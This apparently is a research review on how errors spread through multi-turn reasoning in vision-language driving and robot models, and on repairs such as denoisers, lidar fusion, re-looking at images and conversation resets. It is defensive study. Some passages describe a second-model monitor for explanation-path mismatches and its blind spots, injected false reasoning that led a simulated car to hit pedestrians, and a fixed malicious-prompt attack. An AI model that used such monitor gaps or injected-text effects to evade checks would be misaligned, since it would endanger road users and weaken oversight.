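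The path was usually safe even when the explanation was unreliable. Yu and colleagues judged 17 of the 150 paths unsafe, nine with reliable explanations and eight with unreliable ones. Paths were unsafe in 9% of cases with a reliable explanation and 16% of cases with an unreliable one. In a sample of this size, the difference could be due to chance.

A mismatch between a reliable explanation and its path was a stronger warning of an unsafe path. In 26 of the 100 cases with reliable explanations, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. The reasoning in those seven cases was correct, so an error in it could not have caused the danger.

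To detect mismatches automatically, Yu and colleagues gave a second AI model the explanation, the path and the path's position relative to the lane. When that model was Claude Opus 5.5, it found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 matching pairs. As a safety alarm, it flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones.

Speed is still a problem because the driving model produces a new plan every tenth of a second, while a judge based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds. Jev 1.14, a model that chooses between options without writing text, took about a tenth of a second but flagged 38 of the 91 safe paths. In a test with a smaller judge, waiting for two mismatches in a row reduced false alarms but cut the share of mismatches found from 88% to 60%.

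This kind of monitor can miss propagated errors. If fog hides the car ahead, and the model writes that the road is clear and holds its speed, the path matches the explanation and the monitor would accept it. Two of the nine unsafe paths matched their explanations, as did five of 15 in a separate set that Yu and colleagues picked from hazardous scenes. Catching such cases requires checking the explanation against the scene, which people did in this study.

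### Replacing a robot's reasoning

None of these observations shows whether the reasoning text itself affects what the vehicle does. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalent question for a robot arm by editing the reasoning that the model DeepThinkVLA writes before each short series of movements.

They corrupted text by swapping the names of objects. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They made the swap in the instruction, in the model's reasoning, or in the instruction alone with correct reasoning supplied from outside. To get the correct reasoning, they had the model write it from the original instruction and the current camera image, then inserted it into a run that otherwise received only the corrupted instruction. The robot had ten simulated tabletop tasks, with 600 attempts in each condition:

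| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written by the model from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Correct, supplied from outside | 59.3% |

Inserting correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points of the lost success and improved performance on all ten tasks. The instruction was equally wrong in the last two conditions, so the improvement must come from the inserted reasoning. Swapping objects only in the reasoning lowered success by 20.8 points, even though the instruction was correct. These results are good evidence that an error in written reasoning can change a robot's movements.

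After the repair, success was still 38.0 points below the clean runs, a larger shortfall than the 5 to 15 points Trinh and colleagues had predicted. The corrupted instruction may still have steered the robot towards the wrong object, or the contradiction between the two texts may have disrupted the model's output. The insertion also slightly changed the input format, which could affect the size of the result.

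The experiment does not establish that the model's own mistaken reasoning amplifies the harm from the corrupted instruction. Testing that would require a run with the corrupted instruction and no reasoning, which Trinh and colleagues list among the controls they would still like to add. The supplied reasoning also does more than remove an error, because it gives the robot a goal it could not learn from the rest of its input.

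The choice of tasks matters a great deal for the same reason. All ten tasks take place in one scene, so the robot can tell what to do only from the words. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene determines more of the goal, swapping objects in the reasoning lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points. Driving is usually closer to those tasks, since the cameras show the car ahead whether or not the text mentions it.

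### False reasoning in driving models

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of three driving models in a simulator. The meaning of the text clearly affected how Alpamayo 1.5 drove. On an empty road, text about a car that wasn't there made the vehicle slow down, and after 5.9 seconds it was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. The effect on Alpamayo R1 was three to five times weaker.

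They also placed real obstacles on the road and repeatedly gave Alpamayo 1.5 false text saying that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The model always stopped when it used its own reasoning. Given the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

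This suggests that text has the most influence when the visual evidence is weak, which is worrying for driving in fog. If another car is hard to see, a sentence saying that the road is clear may largely determine the vehicle's path. But Nguyen and colleagues made the pedestrian less prominent by moving it, not by degrading the image. They also warn that the simulator's graphics are unlike the real video used to train the Alpamayo models. This probably weakens the models' vision and exaggerates the influence of the text.

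The third model, ORION, is closer to multi-turn chain-of-thought. It answers questions about the scene, the objects and the driving decision in three rounds, then passes a compressed internal signal to its planner. Changing the text changed ORION's path, but not according to the text's meaning. Replacing the text with reasoning from a moment when the model had braked shortened the predicted path by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's answers also contradicted each other in 14.3% of the 126 cases that Nguyen and colleagues checked by hand.

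ORION nevertheless had the closest agreement between its stated intentions and its actions in most of the tested scenarios, probably because both depend on the same images. An observer who only compared the text with the driving would wrongly conclude that ORION's reasoning determines its driving.

Manalu and colleagues found the same differences between models when they used real driving images. They compared the effect of each change to the text with that of blanking out the cameras. Rewriting the stated decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path about 19% as far as blanking the cameras did, after subtracting the effect of a harmless paraphrase. The figure for R1 was about 15%, but two other ways of changing the decision had much less effect. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

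Manalu and colleagues also report that Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the side the model had named, left or right, in only 71 of 155 cases. This may understate how well the model follows its reasoning, because the endpoint can be misleading on a bend. Yu and colleagues show a path that correctly nudges left within its lane but ends 6.6 metres to the right because the lane curves right. If the endpoint was measured without regard to the lane, many small manoeuvres would seem to contradict the model's reasoning.

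### Reconciling the results

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 1 (another name for R1) with garbled text input and intact camera images. Both the explanations and the paths could go wrong, but the sizes of the two changes were only weakly correlated. Sometimes the explanation changed a lot while the path barely moved, or the reverse. This seems to conflict with the robot experiment, where changing the reasoning changed what the robot did on every task, and with the strong link that Priyadershi and Frtunikj found in the same family of models.

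The kind of corruption can explain much of the difference. Fog and noise damage the images used for both the explanation and the path, so the two tend to fail together even if neither causes the other. Garbled text doesn't affect the images, so the explanation may change while clear images and the car's past motion keep the path roughly the same. In the robot tasks, the goal was given only in words, so a model that got the words wrong had no other source for the goal.

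The measures also differ. The text can affect the path even if the size of a change in the text correlates only weakly with the size of the resulting change in the path. Changing "stop" to "go" is a small edit that should move the path a lot, while replacing one reason for braking with another might not change the path.

Architecture also explains part of the difference between models. DeepThinkVLA generates its movements from a context that contains the reasoning as text. In the Alpamayo models, a separate path generator uses both the visual information and the text. ORION's planner receives only the compressed signal, which seems to lose the meaning of the answers. But architecture can't explain all of the difference, since Alpamayo 1.5 and R1 share an architecture and respond to text very differently.

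Nguyen and colleagues attribute the stronger response of Alpamayo 1.5 to reinforcement learning intended to align its actions with its reasoning, although they also note that it has a stronger underlying model and more training data. Yu and colleagues report that *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of training often improved the paths of Alpamayo models while their explanations stayed the same or got worse. This could be a problem, because errors in reasoning matter more when a model follows its reasoning more closely. Teymoorianfard and colleagues saw a hint of this in Alpamayo 1.5. Its explanations were harder to corrupt than those of Alpamayo 1, but when they did change, safety measures such as the collision rate got worse more consistently.

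Comparisons between models also suggest that better reasoning does not always come with better driving. Across the 13 models in *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no significant correlation between accuracy on questions about what causes a car's behaviour and accuracy in predicting its path. In *Drive-P2D*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found mostly weak correlations between scores on perception and decision questions. Neither result shows whether one answer influences the next.

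A designer can also choose how the text affects the vehicle's path. Jain and colleagues kept a driving planner fixed and had a separate VLM write down facts about the scene, such as the colour of a traffic light and the free distance ahead. Two learned components that read these facts did not detectably benefit from them. A simple rule that removed or shortened paths contradicting the facts raised the planner's score on a difficult version of the NAVSIM test by 2.4 points. When the facts came from a different scene, the same rule lowered the score by about 1.1 points compared with using no rule. The benefit of the correct facts is uncertain, because the rule scored only 2.0 points higher than a control that altered the same moments without using any facts, and the range for this difference included zero.

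Such a rule makes it easy to trace an intervention to the fact that caused it, but it also guarantees that some false facts will affect the driving. The VLM missed about a third of the red lights in real images before it was given extra training aimed at its most common mistakes.

The rebuilt DriveVLM writes its waypoints as text after its earlier answers, so those answers could influence the path directly. AutoVLA, another model that Manalu and colleagues tested, also generates its path token by token after its reasoning. Missing or meaningless reasoning text affected AutoVLA's path more than most changes to what the text said. DriveVLM's path therefore may not follow the meaning of its scene description, even though the two models generate their paths in a similar way.

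## Can better visual evidence stop the error early?

A clearer camera view of the road is a sensible place to start, because it would help whether a model's written answers influence its path or fog degrades the answers and the path separately. A small gain in accuracy per turn can also grow over several turns. By the product rule, raising that accuracy from 90% to 94% increases the chance of three correct turns from 73% to 83%.

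A repair can only make better use of the detail left in a foggy image or bring in evidence from another source, because it cannot recover detail that the fog has removed.

### Filters and trained denoisers

The easiest repair is to clean the image before the model receives it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard filters on Alpamayo R1. Two blur the image slightly, two replace each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and one applies JPEG compression. The sixth, a bilateral filter, preserves edges by averaging only neighbouring pixels of similar colour. For each filter, the researchers measured how far the path predicted from damaged images deviated from the path predicted from clean images.

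The bilateral filter did best, but it reduced the average deviation by only 0.7 metres, from about 22. On the likely reading of the paper's formula, that is less than 0.1 metres per waypoint. None of the gains was statistically significant after correction for testing six filters. The test included fog and darkness, which none of the filters is designed to handle, so the results are weak evidence about software built to remove haze or brighten dark images.

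The average change is small because large changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The filters reduced the deviation by 9.8 metres where it was above 30 metres, but increased it by 7.9 metres where it was below 10 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that smoothing makes a mildly damaged image less like the images the model was trained on. Because mild damage is much more common than severe damage, they advise against leaving a filter on all the time and recommend filtering that adapts to severity.

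Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Even slight changes to the pixels can alter Alpamayo R1's explanation and path. If a filter simply led to another, equally erratic path, the largest deviations would tend to shrink and the smallest to grow. Four of the six filters helped less in the heaviest noise than in moderate noise, which gives this explanation some support. Grouping the runs by the strength of the damage, rather than by the size of the deviation, would test more fairly whether filters suit severe cases.

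A more ambitious approach is to clean the input with trained denoisers. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* (2026) cleans images with neural networks trained on particular kinds of damage, and rewrites damaged questions with a prompted text denoiser. It covers 18 kinds of image damage, including fog, rain and snow, and 18 kinds of text damage. With five older VLMs, this raised overall accuracy by up to 5.5%, and by up to 9% on some tasks.

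Much of the benefit seems to come from repairing the text. According to the paper's supplementary material, three of the five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with the question repaired and the image left damaged. The other two did best with both repaired, and none did best with only the image repaired. Repairing the image helped Gemini when the damage was rain, but when the damage was elastic distortion, it lowered Gemini's accuracy more than any other model's.

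The restored images also show why bad weather is difficult. On a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means an exact match with the clean image, the best denoiser reached 0.90 for motion blur but only 0.82 for fog and 0.75 for rain. The networks learned by minimising the mean squared pixel error on 224 by 224 images. This kind of training tends to blur ambiguous areas, so it could smooth away a distant car.

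Text repair might help the rebuilt DriveVLM, whose worst failure came from random changes to characters in its prompt. A language model can easily recognize that "wher ar the two blue lego figure" is missing some letters, but it could not recover the original value of a changed digit in the car's past position. Changed digits of this kind are one possible cause of the failure.

Another approach is to correct the features that the vision encoder passes to the language model. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adds denoising inside the model during training. At the highest severity tested, this improved results on all 11 benchmarks for noise, blur, weather and digital corruption, with both LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL. The improvement over the ordinary models grew as the corruption got worse.

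*Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters* (2026) instead adds small trainable modules to an encoder whose weights stay fixed. According to the paper, damaged features can move closer to clean ones and still be unlike anything the language model has learned to interpret, so training also pushes them into the range that clean images produce. This avoids a separate restoration step, which takes time and can change the image's meaning. In a system such as DriveVLM, a better encoder would help at every turn because every prompt includes the images.

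### Lidar, and a teacher chosen by confidence

Lidar can supply evidence that a foggy camera image lacks. The full version of RoboDriveVLM, the short-dialogue system built by Liao and colleagues, converts lidar and radar readings into overhead images of the scene. The lidar image encodes height, and the radar image shows the speeds of nearby objects as lines. The model can predict a path from the cameras alone, from lidar alone or from all the sensors together. With all the sensors, fog raises its average error from 0.39 to 0.41 metres, while the camera-only version's error rises from 0.43 to 0.62 metres.

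Darkness is a surprising exception, because Liao and colleagues left the lidar data undamaged in this condition. In severe darkness, the model's error still rose to 0.91 metres, slightly above the camera-only version's 0.89. Evidently, a second sensor is not enough if the model keeps relying on the one that has failed.

Their test-time adaptation is meant to correct this. It adjusts the model shortly before the test and needs no correct paths to learn from:

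1. Liao and colleagues draw 32 random samples from the test data.
2. For each sample, the model writes one path from the cameras, one from lidar and one from all the sensors combined.
3. The software multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in each path, and selects the path with the highest product.
4. The selected path becomes the teacher. An update to the model's weights brings its predictions closer to the teacher's token probabilities.
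5. The weights then stay fixed for the test, so the adaptation adds no delay when the model predicts a path.

In symbols, with k standing for camera, lidar or combined input, and s_i for the i-th token of a path, the teacher is

S* = the S^(k) with the largest value of Π_i P(s_i^(k) | s_1^(k), …, s_(i−1)^(k))

These are some of the results:

| | Camera only | All sensors | All sensors, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
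| Average error, clean | 0.43 m | 0.39 m | 0.39 m |
| Average error, fog | 0.62 m | 0.41 m | 0.44 m |
| Average error, darkness | 0.65 m | 0.57 m | 0.50 m |
| Average error, missing words | 1.92 m | 1.35 m | 0.67 m |
| Invalid outputs, malicious attack | 2,784 | 2,916 | 32 |

With missing words, adaptation halves the error from 1.35 to 0.67 metres, but this is still 71% above the clean error, and the collision rate remains more than three times its clean level. The error also falls in darkness, but it rises slightly under the other five sensor corruptions. Collision rates fall very slightly under all six sensor corruptions. In fog, the rate drops from 0.17% to 0.14%, or from about ten collisions to eight if the rates are shares of the 5,689 predictions. Averaged over all 11 corruptions, MCL2 falls from 135% to 115%, and all of that improvement comes from missing words and the malicious attack.

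It is surprising that comparing sensors should help most with those two, since both leave the sensors intact. The improvement may simply come from the examples used to adapt the model. The malicious sentence always has the same wording, so 32 examples could be enough for the model to learn to ignore it. Testing the adapted model on an attack with new wording would show whether it learned anything more general.

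The method's main weakness is that it chooses the teacher by the model's own confidence. Most of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, so the model probably assigns a high probability to a straight path at constant speed. If the cameras miss a car in fog, the camera-based path may get a higher probability than the lidar-based path, for which the model must also predict how hard to brake. The adaptation would then train the lidar prediction, which accounts for the car, to match the mistaken camera prediction.

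Multiplying probabilities also favours short outputs. A 40-token path at 0.95 per token scores about 0.13, while a three-token "HAHA" at 0.90 per token scores 0.73. By this rule, the malicious reply should often become the teacher, but adaptation nearly eliminated such replies. Liao and colleagues may have discarded invalid outputs before choosing, though their description does not mention this step. They criticise earlier adaptation methods because a language model's confidence depends on the length of its output, so they knew about the general problem.

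They did not apply the adaptation to DriveVLM or OpenEMMA, the two systems that they say accumulate errors. Both take only camera images, so the method would need changes to work with them. The adaptation succeeded with missing words in a model that uses a short dialogue, but this is not evidence that it can stop an error from spreading through a long one.

### More regions from the same image

Xu and colleagues tried to make Visual CoT less dependent on a single crop. They added Grounding DINO, a detector that matches text to parts of an image, to find regions related to the question. The software keeps every region with a confidence score above a threshold, typically 0.4. Visual CoT then receives these extra crops together with the whole image and its own crop. Neither model needs retraining.

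This raised accuracy on damaged images by about 6% on average, and often by more than 10% on DocVQA. Xu and colleagues do not specify whether 6% means percentage points or a relative increase. Image damage had lowered the stepwise version's accuracy by 11.4 points on average. A gain of six points would recover about half of that loss, but a relative increase of 6% would be only 2.3 points, or about a fifth of it.

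Extra regions can compensate for one badly placed box. But all the crops come from the same damaged image, so they cannot restore a line of print that blur has made unreadable. The detector's confidence is also likely to fall as the image gets worse, so a fixed threshold might leave the model with the fewest extra regions when it needs them most.

The comparison covers damaged images. If the extra regions helped just as much on clean ones, Visual CoT would be more accurate but about as fragile as before.

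### Looking at the image again

The recovery at the last turn of MM-Snowball depended on clear images and on a user asking the model to look again. Jiang and colleagues say this turn does not measure whether a model can recover by itself. A car would need something else to trigger the request, or would have to make it every time.

Besides reinserting the image, Tian, Zou and colleagues tried adding a sentence such as "I need to see the image" at intervals in the reasoning. This raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by about 0.6 points, less than half the gain from reinserting the image. The rebuilt DriveVLM already resends its frames at every turn, so OpenEMMA may benefit more from this kind of repair.

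CAVR, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, returns to the image automatically and needs no extra training. One of its two mechanisms monitors the model's uncertainty as it writes. At a given layer of the network, CAVR calculates the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many tokens. If the entropy passes a threshold, CAVR retrieves the image tokens most similar to the model's current internal state and mixes them into the layer's output:

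new output = (1 − λ) × usual output + λ × retrieved image information

The other mechanism decides how far to trust the conversation. For each token, the model makes one prediction from the image, history and question, another from the image and question, and a third from the question alone. CAVR compares the two history-free predictions to find out how much the image changes the answer. It calls this difference τ, and uses it to set the weight α of the prediction made without the history:

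α = min(βτ, 1)

final scores = (1 − α) × scores with history + α × scores without history

Here β controls the sensitivity. If the image greatly changes the prediction, α reaches 1 and the history no longer affects that token.

CAVR barely improves accuracy at turn five. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rises from 3.15% to 3.50% (from 63 correct answers to 70 in 2,000 dialogues), and LLaVA-1.5's rises from 0.50% to 0.65%, a gain of three dialogues. CAVR beats the six other methods in the comparison at that turn, but none of them makes much difference either. Even at turn six, when the user asks for another look, CAVR adds only one percentage point for Qwen2.5-VL and two for LLaVA-1.5. These results do not support Jiang and colleagues' claim that CAVR "significantly flattens" the decline in accuracy, or their description of it as a "hallucination circuit breaker".

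The questions may limit what CAVR can do. Without the history, the "it" in turn four's question has no clear meaning, and turn five's question repeats the false premise anyway. The uncertainty check may also fail to trigger when the model is confidently wrong.

Fog would also be a problem, because τ measures how much the image affects the answer, not whether the image is reliable. Suppose a model correctly describes a car ahead, and thicker fog then hides the car. The new frame might look convincingly like an empty road, and CAVR could let that frame override the correct description.

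### Rewarding attention to the image

VAPO, a training method developed by Tian, Zou and colleagues, is designed to keep a model's reasoning tied to the image from the start. GPT-5 writes a set of claims about each training image, half true and half false, without seeing the question, so the claims depend only on the image. During training, the software cuts off the model's reasoning at 20 random points, inserts a claim at each, and prompts the model to judge whether it is true. The perception score is the share of claims the model judges correctly.

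Later checks count for more, because that is where Tian, Zou and colleagues had found perception getting worse. A check at position a in a text of length T has the weight exp(1.5 × a/T), so one at the very end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the beginning. The total reward is

R = R_accuracy + R_format + 0.1 × R_perception

with the perception term included only if the final answer is correct. Otherwise, the model could raise its perception score by barely reasoning at all.

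The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.1% on six maths benchmarks and 63.1% on four general ones. Vision-R1, the best of the other open models in the comparison, scored 49.1% and 59.9%. These models also differ in their training data, so a more informative experiment is one in which Tian, Zou and colleagues varied the number of checks from zero (ordinary reinforcement learning) to 20. Accuracy rose quickly at first and levelled off near 20. When they interrupted the finished model's reasoning at different points, its accuracy kept rising to the end instead of declining.

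VAPO therefore has better evidence behind it than CAVR, but its main tests do not involve damaged images. Its training also forces a choice between yes and no. In dense fog, the right response to "there is a car ahead" may be that the image is too unclear to tell, but VAPO does not reward that answer.

### Training models to describe the damage

Some recent work trains models to recognise that an image is damaged. In *Robust-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer in four parts. The model names the types of damage and their intensity, explains how they affect the content, reasons as if the image were clean, and draws a conclusion. The 10,000 training examples are photographs with random amounts of 16 kinds of damage, such as motion blur, darkness, a dirty lens and compression.

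After initial training on these examples, the model is rewarded for identifying the damage. Naming the right type scores 1 minus the error in intensity, so an estimate of 0.6 for a true value of 0.8 scores 0.8. Naming a wrong type subtracts 1. Taken literally, the published formula compares every type the model names with every type present. A perfect description of three kinds of damage would then score 3 − 6 = −3, while naming only one of them would score −1. The training software presumably handles this differently, since the formula would otherwise encourage the model to leave damage out.

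A second reward encourages longer reasoning when the damage is worse. Tang and colleagues added it after finding that another model, Seed-1.5-VL, needed longer reasoning to stay accurate on more heavily damaged images. This is weak evidence against the idea that extra steps mainly add chances for error, at least when some of the steps deal with the damage.

Tang and colleagues report that Robust-R1 outperformed both general and specially hardened models on R-Bench, a benchmark of images with realistic damage at low, medium and high intensity. On three other benchmarks, it lost less accuracy than the other models as the damage increased. They kept the vision encoder fixed, so the improvement must come from better use of the same visual features.

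The training data may also teach the model to guess. GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it wrote the "clean" reasoning, so the text can include details that the damaged photograph no longer shows. A model that imitates this text may learn to fill gaps with the most plausible details. Such guesses will often be right in a quiz about everyday photographs, but on a foggy road the model may guess that an occupied lane is empty. The 16 kinds of damage do not include fog, rain or snow.

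*Robust-U1* (2026) has the model restore the damaged image, then answer using both versions. The model learns to take most of the content from the restored image and resolve ambiguities with the damaged one. Keeping the damaged image is a sensible precaution, because some of the restored image is made up. In a multi-turn system, the restored image would also be added to the context as another intermediate result. If the restoration replaced a half-hidden car with an empty lane, later turns would receive an image with the car missing.

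Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose training models to express uncertainty when their input is degraded. There is a good case for this because some damaged images do not contain the answer. In the denoiser study, people answered only about 80% of the corrupted questions correctly. A driving model trained this way might write "fog, nothing visible beyond 50 metres" instead of "Critical objects: none". The planning turn would then include a true statement that gives a reason to slow down. Robust-R1 learns to identify degradation such as fog, but neither of its two rewards depends on how cautious its conclusion is.

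## Can the conversation itself be repaired?

Once "Critical objects: none" is in the context, a designer can restart the dialogue or let it continue. Restarting removes the false object list along with whatever the model got right, such as the fog, the time of day and the lane layout, while continuing keeps both. Several research groups have looked for a middle option in text models, mostly using the split requests from Laban and Hayashi's benchmark, in which a user reveals a task one piece at a time.

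### Deleting the model's earlier answers

One compromise is to keep the user's messages and delete the model's. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tried this on finished conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced every answer except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again.

Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, because large gains and losses partly cancelled out. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, 303 of 595 failures became successes (50.9%), and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures (14.7%). Scores rose by 0.22 on tool calls and fell by 0.13 on programming, perhaps because the earlier code was worth keeping. Some answers would have changed anyway, since a model's output varies from run to run. The length of the deleted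 text seems not to matter, because on a subset of 264 conversations the gain was 0.068 with filler of about the same length and 0.069 with the single word.

Li, Li and colleagues then looked for individual harmful answers. They took 237 conversations that had scored worse than the single-message version, replaced one answer at a time, and let the model regenerate everything after it. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the score. But each conversation had about six possible replacements, and all the conversations had scored badly the first time, so some would have improved by luck. A control with Qwen3-14B compared edited replays with unedited ones. Of 219 edits, 57 improved the score, 35 lowered it and 127 made no difference.

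An answer's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to the effect of removing it. A rule that drops answers by age, like the sliding window that helped with running sums, would therefore often remove the wrong ones. The experiment also can't be used to choose which answers to delete during a live conversation, because identifying a harmful answer requires the final score.

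*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations between people and chatbots. Replacing each of the chatbot's earlier answers with a one-sentence summary often gave responses at least as good as those with the full history, while using about an eighth of the context. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' later messages could be answered without any history.

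Huang and colleagues also found that 14.3% of GPT-5.2's responses showed "context pollution", in which an error or habit from an earlier answer carries over. In one conversation, a user asked for code using one method of data analysis and later switched to another, but the model kept a setting that belonged only to the first. When they replaced the earlier answers with filler of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This is largely to be expected, because the filler contained nothing to carry over.

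In most of these tests, the user's messages contained everything the model needed. In a driving dialogue, most of the evidence is in the images. Without the earlier answers, the rebuilt DriveVLM would still have the frames and the vehicle's recent path, so it would in effect answer the planning question directly. OpenEMMA would have only the vehicle's past motion. Summaries would not help much either, since "no critical objects" is already a summary.

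### Restating the task and starting afresh

Repeating the user's information at the end of a conversation recovers some of the lost accuracy, but the old answers stay in the context. ERGO, a method from Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, removes them when the model becomes less certain. At each turn, the software calculates the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over the n tokens of the answer:

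H = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_v P_i(v) log P_i(v)

Here P_i(v) is the probability of token v at position i. If H rises by more than a set threshold from one turn to the next, the software resets the conversation:

1. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as one prompt.
2. A fresh copy of the model, with no memory of the conversation, answers that prompt.
3. The conversation continues from the new prompt and answer.

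These are the average scores over five tasks:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| One piece per turn | 44.3 | 51.4 |
| Earlier pieces repeated at every turn | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| All pieces restated once at the end | 57.7 | 66.3 |
| ERGO | 71.8 | 75.6 |

ERGO seems to recover nearly everything, but the resets can't easily account for so large a gain. GPT-4o triggered one reset per 51 pieces of information on average, and a task has about six pieces, so only about one conversation in eight had a reset. Even if every reset turned a score of 0 into 100, the average score would rise by about 12 points, but the table shows a rise of 24. Resets may have been much more common than average on some tasks. Another possible explanation is that Khalid and colleagues took their comparison scores from Laban and Hayashi's paper instead of running those conditions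 again.

The comparison of different reset triggers is more convincing. With Llama 3.1 8B on tool calls, ERGO's entropy-based resets raised accuracy by 12.5 points. Resetting after every five pieces raised it by 8.5 points and resetting at random by 4.5, even though both used more resets than ERGO. The test had only 50 questions per task, but it suggests that rising uncertainty can help identify when to intervene.

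Resetting too often can lose details, because each rewrite may leave something out. Resetting also discards anything useful that only the model contributed. Like CAVR's uncertainty check, ERGO may fail to trigger when the model is confidently wrong.

*SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole history and labels each piece as "confirmed" or "uncertain" before the final answer. The labels depend on how closely a piece matches a general statement of the goal, how many words the two share, and where the piece occurs in the conversation. SeDT beat the unlabelled conversation with all three models on all three tasks.

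However, the labels measure relevance rather than truth. In the paper's example, both the question and a fact needed to answer it are labelled "uncertain". A false statement that there are no critical objects would be highly relevant to planning, so it might well be labelled "confirmed".

### Finding the misread constraint

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, try to locate the error so that the assistant can remove it and keep the rest. Their method, Loci, starts when the user rejects a proposal. It works on a list of constraints that records how the assistant interpreted each exchange. If a wrong interpretation excludes what the user wants, every proposal that fits the list will be wrong.

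Suppose a user wants a nonstop flight for under $300 and says "not before 6 p.m." The assistant records the first two constraints correctly but records the third as "before 6 p.m." (This misreading comes from Morosini and colleagues; the flights and numbers below are invented.) Only a 9 a.m. flight fits all three recorded constraints, so the assistant offers it, and the user turns it down. If the assistant keeps the whole list, it has nothing left to offer. Five other flights are available:

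| Flight | Recorded constraints it breaks | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:30 p.m., nonstop, $280 | Time | 0.081 | 31.0% |
| 8:00 p.m., nonstop, $260 | Time | 0.081 | 31.0% |
| 10:00 a.m., one stop, $200 | Nonstop | 0.081 | 31.0% |
| 7:30 p.m., nonstop, $350 | Time and price | 0.009 | 3.4% |
| 9:00 p.m., one stop, $210 | Time and nonstop | 0.009 | 3.4% |

Loci considers each flight x as the one the user might want. If the user wants the 6:30 flight, the assistant must have misread the time, but the other two constraints can be right. For each recorded constraint i, the flight gets a factor

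L_i(x) = ρ if the flight satisfies the constraint, or (1 − ρ) × q_i(x) if it does not

Here ρ is the assumed reliability of a recorded constraint, and q_i(x) is the chance that a misreading would have produced that constraint if the user wanted flight x. The table uses ρ = 0.9 and assumes only one way to misread each constraint, so q_i(x) = 1. The 6:30 flight breaks one constraint and satisfies two, so its weight is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. If all the flights were equally likely beforehand, dividing each weight by the total gives the probability b(x) that the user wants that flight.

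The probability that constraint i is wrong is then the total probability of the flights it excludes:

c_i = Σ b(x), summed over every flight x that constraint i excludes

This comes to 69% for the time constraint, 34% for "nonstop" and 3% for the price. The three add up to more than 100% because more than one constraint may be wrong.

The assistant can use two thresholds to decide what to do with the most suspect constraint. It keeps the constraint below the lower threshold, removes it without asking above the upper one, and checks with the user in between. With thresholds of 40% and 90%, the assistant would ask whether the user wants to leave before 6 p.m., hear "no", and remove that constraint. "Nonstop" would then be the most suspect, but the assistant would keep it because 34% is below the lower threshold. The 6:30 and 8:00 flights fit the remaining constraints, so one more question or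 guess should be enough to choose between them. After a restart, the assistant would have to ask about all three constraints again.

With an upper threshold of 60%, the assistant would have removed the time constraint without asking. That would have avoided a question here, but if the user had wanted the 10 a.m. flight, the assistant would have discarded a correct constraint and kept the wrong one.

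### How well Loci works, and what it needs

Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on a version of Twenty Questions in which they inserted the misreadings themselves. At low error rates, Loci and the best alternative did about equally well. At the highest rate, a 50% chance of a misreading at each turn, Loci ranked a wrong constraint first in 74.4% of failed games, compared with 62.8% for the alternative. These games contained 2.7 wrong constraints on average, and finding any one of them counted as a success. The alternative counts how many candidates would become possible again if the assistant dropped one constraint, so it works best when there is only one error.

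In a more realistic version, Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own questions and made its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, the researchers counted the additional questions, checks and wrong guesses before the right one. These are the averages over four subjects (animals, food, objects and places):

| Method | Additional interactions |
|---|---|
| Restart | 41.8 |
| Check the latest constraint first | 20.2 |
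| Loci, always checking | 12.0 |
| Loci, always removing | 11.1 |
| Loci, with all three options | 8.1 |

With all three options, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer interactions than the best alternative in each subject. When it always checked with the user, as most of the alternatives did, the reduction was 35% to 50%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from finding the error, and the rest from skipping some of the checks. Loci also needed 41% fewer interactions on average than asking Llama to find its own mistakes.

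Restarting does not always add so much work. In a test based on hotel and restaurant bookings, a direct question could easily recover a lost detail, and restarting was the best alternative to Loci, taking 3.17 interactions compared with Loci's 2.63. Removing suspect constraints without asking took even fewer interactions than Loci's full policy. Careful repair is most useful when the information is hard to collect again.

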